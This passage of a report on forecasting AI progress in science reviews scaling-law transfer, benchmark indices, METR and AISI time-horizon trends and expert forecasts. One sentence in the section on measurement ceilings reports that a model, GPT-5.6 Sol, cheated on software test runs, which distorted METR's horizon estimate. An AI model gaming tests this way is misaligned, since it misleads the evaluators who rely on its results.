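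In the other test, they started from a law for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and predicted the law for language models trained on discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when patients leave hospital. They estimated ν, κ and μ by merging tokens in the web text. No formula gives ρ for a change from web pages to medical reports, so they compressed both collections with gzip, a file-compression program. The compressed summaries were 54 per cent of the size of the same amount of web text after compression, so the team used 0.54 as ρ.

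They then trained models on the target data to check the predictions. The table includes two further tests on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The last two columns compare the method's error with the error from assuming that the source exponent doesn't change.

| Test | ρ | Source data exponent | Predicted | Measured | Error (per cent) | Error assuming no change (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
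| Clinical signals, least noise | 0.75 | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.284 | 4.2 | 13 |
| Clinical signals, more noise | 0.50 | 0.320 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 2.9 | 31 |
| Clinical signals, most noise | 0.25 | 0.323 | 0.182 | 0.193 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Web text to discharge summaries | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.321 | 0.325 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Photographs, coarser pixel values | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.225 | 0.197 | 14 | 42 |
| Photographs, added noise | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.277 | 0.252 | 10 | 23 |

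The paper claims to recover the exponents to within 3 per cent, but only two of these six results meet that standard. One of them, the test on discharge summaries, gives no evidence that ρ helps to predict how the exponent differs between two kinds of text, because assuming no change does just as well. On the noisy signals, the method did much better than assuming no change, but an existing formula that treats poor data as fewer useful examples was almost as accurate at the two lower noise levels.

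The way the method derives its exponents is also a problem. For any given ρ, the factor ρ^(−ν) multiplies B but doesn't change β. Han and colleagues use their formula to calculate predicted losses, fit Hoffmann's formula to those losses, and report the exponent from this second fit. But the predicted losses already follow Hoffmann's formula with the source exponent, so an unrestricted fit should return that exponent exactly. The drop from 0.323 to 0.182 must therefore come from how they did the second fit. They acknowledge in the appendix that this exponent depends on the fitting procedure as well as on ρ.

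### The predicted irreducible loss

The formula does predict the irreducible loss. This loss was 2.80 nats for OpenWebText and 4.41 for discharge summaries, where the formula predicted 4.00. The formula therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the increase, while two rival formulas missed the measured value by about 1 nat. Its error of 0.41 nats is still larger than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under Hoffmann's constants, and about 45 times the gap in the Direct Approach example.

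The prediction also depends on how the forecaster estimates ρ. Han and colleagues tried three estimators:

| Estimator | ρ | Predicted irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 0.71 | 3.56 |
| Predictability of three-word sequences | 0.57 | 3.92 |
| Compression with gzip | 0.54 | 4.00 |

The compression estimate came closest to the measured value of 4.41. A forecaster with no training runs in the target domain would have no measured value to check estimates against, so they would have to choose an estimator another way.

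It is also unclear why the method should work here. Text that compresses well is repetitive, so its next token should be easier to predict, yet the method predicts a higher loss for more compressible text. The derivation assumes that only the input changes and H(Y) stays the same, but replacing web pages with discharge summaries also changes the tokens to be predicted. Han and colleagues report a similar effect in their own experiments, where merging tokens reduced the vocabulary and lowered the loss. The prediction may have been right partly by luck, so the method needs testing on more pairs of collections.

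The fitted irreducible losses are about 1.5 for clean clinical signals and higher for noisy ones, but a model that gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of dying has a cross-entropy of only 0.69 nats. Either the loss is on some other scale or the fitted values are not true minimums. The paper also gives two measured values for the noisiest signals, 5.14 in its main results and 4.15 in the appendix.

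Even a perfect result on discharge summaries would be limited evidence about science, because the summaries are still English text and the models learned from them in the same way, by predicting the next token. Han and colleagues consider the method less reliable for moving from ordinary text to computer code, and say it has no natural way to move from text to images. They also warn that their estimates of ρ may fail when the target contains information that the source lacks, and scientific papers contain a lot of such information. If gzip compressed papers less than web text, ρ would be above 1, which the formula does not allow.

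### Which domains each method suits

The table shows where each method could work among the three kinds of target domain from the first section.

| Method | Needed from the target domain | Language models on scientific text | Models of scientific data | Research agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | hundreds of tiny runs per size | yes, for loss | yes, if the runs cover any bends | no |
| Loss-to-loss prediction | about eight small runs | yes, for loss | untested; most plausible between similar datasets | no |
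| Learned predictors | the first fifth of a run, with task scores | yes, for benchmarks | only with many earlier runs to learn from | untested |
| Meta-Scaling Laws | a sample of data, or a known level of noise | possibly, for closely related text | possibly, for noisier versions of the same data | no |

For scientific data, borrowing a scaling law is most plausible when the source is close to the target. A materials team could use loss-to-loss prediction to extend a law from one set of calculated crystals to another, or the formula from *Meta-Scaling Laws* to estimate how much a noisier instrument would reduce accuracy. Someone must first measure a law for crystals or for the instrument's data.

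None of these methods is ready for research agents. The small models would fail every project, and loss-to-loss prediction and *Meta-Scaling Laws* predict only a loss. A learned predictor could in principle work with success rates, but it would need graded research projects from many models at many stages of training.

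## Forecasting from benchmarks, trends over time and expert judgement

A forecaster who has no scaling law for a domain or a closely related one can still use models' scores on other benchmarks, extend a trend from past years, or ask experts. These methods take little new work because most of the results they need already exist, but each replaces the missing law with an assumption. Using other benchmarks assumes that they test the same abilities the domain requires. Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at a similar pace, and asking experts assumes that they know something the measurements don't capture.

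### Inferring a score from other scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) builds scaling laws from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A simple law relating compute to scores fits these models badly because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the law into two steps. Training compute determines a model's position on a few general capability scales, and that position determines its score on a particular task. Model families differ only in the first step, so a forecaster can fit the second step to all the models together.

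With this method, abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from small models. Simpler benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Agents in 2024 could do far less than they can now, so this success does not show that the same curves hold for research projects that last days.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, uses a single scale. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A logistic curve gives the expected score:

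score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If a is 0.2, a model 5 points above that level scores 73 per cent and one 10 points above it scores 88 per cent. Researchers can use the scale to compare an old model with a new one that never took the same tests, because models from the years between took some of the old model's tests and some of the new one's.

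Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To use it for chemistry, a forecaster would test existing models on a chemistry benchmark, fit the benchmark's slope (a) and difficulty (D), and read off the expected score at a higher ECI. The forecast fails if chemistry depends heavily on something the index does not measure.

### What a single factor leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the variation in benchmark scores one factor can explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation, then the one that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

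The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA to 0.19 for the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the post's title. The remaining components looked like noise.

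For a specialised domain, that remainder may matter a great deal. The analysis can identify an ability as a separate factor only if several benchmarks depend on it. If only one benchmark tested planning laboratory experiments, that skill would be hard to distinguish from random error. Many models also lack scores on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the nearest results in the data, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

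In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the analysis provides little evidence about laboratory science. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but the lowest correlation was 0.46.

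Release dates account for some of this agreement. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span a long period tend to agree even when they rank current models differently. A rank correlation also does not measure how fast scores improve. Models can rank in the same order on two benchmarks while their scores rise from 10 to 90 per cent on one and from 10 to 15 per cent on the other.

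The general factor may poorly capture the ability to predict experimental results. In the *SciPredict* study, this ability was only loosely related to exam scores, though the study tested few models.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend over calendar time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

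METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With this β, the horizon for 80 per cent success is about a fifth of the horizon for 50 per cent. If the curve holds at such high success rates, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks shorter than five minutes.

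A model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a time horizon does not mean that it can do half of any job of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are also new to each project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer more than those of someone who knows the work.

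METR (2026) put the average doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields.

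| Domain | Benchmarks or data | 50 per cent horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | GPQA, MATH, practice mathematics contests, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla data | measured by a different method | about 20 months |
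| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | no meaningful value | no meaningful value |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but capability levels differed greatly between domains. Epoch AI notes that the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40 per cent of OSWorld's computer tasks, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. It also notes that the same generation of AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

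Many of METR's estimates are rough. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6. Several benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and some horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in their benchmark. METR warns that any single result is noisy.

The method also works only if longer tasks are harder for AI, which is not always true. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which measures the video's length more than the model's ability. Laboratory work could cause a similar problem when an experiment takes weeks only because cells grow slowly.

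### Equal growth from different starting levels

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours. The horizon is now 2 hours in one domain and 50 times shorter, or 2.4 minutes, in another. To reach 40 hours, it must double 4.3 times in the first domain and 10 times in the second. The table shows how many years this takes at three doubling times from METR's work.

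| Current horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.4 minutes | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 16.6 years |

With a doubling time of four months, the second domain is always 1.9 years behind, which is close to METR's estimate that computer use lagged by about two years. With slower growth, the same difference in level means a much longer delay. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 has a similar effect, because it adds 2.3 doublings, which take nine months at the fastest rate in the table and nearly four years at the slowest.

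To predict a date, a forecaster who borrows a growth rate from another domain also needs the current level of capability in the target domain. Measuring that level requires testing existing models on gradable tasks with known human completion times.

### A separate series for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a test system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 80 per cent success and with at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

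In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks, at the same success rate. This agreement makes it less likely that either trend comes from one organisation's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about chemistry or medicine, because cyber and software tasks test related skills.

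AISI's estimate of the doubling time has changed quickly, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months. For a domain that needs a 50-fold longer horizon, this revision brings the forecast date forward by about a year and a half. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tasks also became too easy to give good measurements of these models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

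### The ceiling on current measurements

METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models are imprecise. Lee reports that its 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR warned that estimates above that length were unreliable.

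METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

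Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure current performance and don't show how quickly it is improving.

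A trend's pace can also change because developers change how they work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a separate investigation in which METR estimated that the benchmark index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Forecasters would have missed this change if they had extended the earlier trend, and extending the new one assumes that the cause will last.

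### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeeded at internal research tasks. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also differed widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

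METR's formula gives a rough idea of the trend behind these figures, if each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two groups of tasks are too few to determine the curve, and the 80 per cent values lie well outside the data. Still, the calculation suggests that the length of tasks models complete half the time can grow quickly while the length they complete dependably grows slowly. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

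Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds slow growth in OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon. He estimates that horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. At a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap amounts to 20 months of progress.

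Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He inferred the benchmark horizons from capability-index scores instead of measuring them directly. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But the gap is large enough that forecasters should not treat a date from a benchmark trend as a date for real research.

### Expert forecasts and their record

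The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks specialists about the future of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered science and medicine. Its 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. None of these groups is made up of chemists, biologists or doctors, who would know most about the obstacles in their own fields.

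Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Experts disagreed a lot, which the median does not show. Across all of LEAP's questions, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

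The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, included four benchmark questions that have since resolved. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and subject experts 24.6 per cent. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on LEAP, its expert panel, is still substantially underestimating progress.

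There appears to be no comparable record for laboratory discoveries or new medicines. Early results from forecasting questions about them will be misleading, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2040. The first questions to resolve will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if their probabilities were accurate.

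Given the benchmark record, it is reasonable to move expert estimates to earlier dates for exam-style questions and mathematics. Moving them for laboratory science too assumes that experts make the same error about slow, physical work as they do about tests that a computer can mark.

### How widely progress is shared

The best reason to extend a trend to an unmeasured domain is that general models have improved at many things together. The same models became better at science questions, programming and operating a computer, and Epoch AI's correlations between benchmark scores are nearly as high across categories as within them. Models released after 2023 also improved at many tasks that their developers were not measuring that year.

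But researchers have mostly measured domains where results are easy to check, which are also where AI is likely to improve fastest. METR acknowledges that nearly all benchmark tasks are of this kind, and could not tell whether AI performance on real tasks lags behind by a constant factor or improves at a slower rate. A constant factor would delay the forecast capabilities by a fixed time, while a slower rate would make the delay grow.

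Epoch AI found evidence of this effect when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI warned that other tasks might not have sped up similarly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He notes that its tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. His conclusion is too dismissive, since the benchmark does record large gains on difficult software tasks, but scientific work commonly involves other people or agents, limited resources and penalties for mistakes.

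The disagreement depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Both would produce similar correlations between scores. Epoch AI counts Claude's uneven performance across benchmarks as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

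Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they weren't trained on, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make separate abilities look more common than they are. In a contingent world, a forecaster would need to know whether any developer plans to fund training in the target domain. Performance in a small scientific field that no developer invests in could fall further behind while the general index keeps rising.
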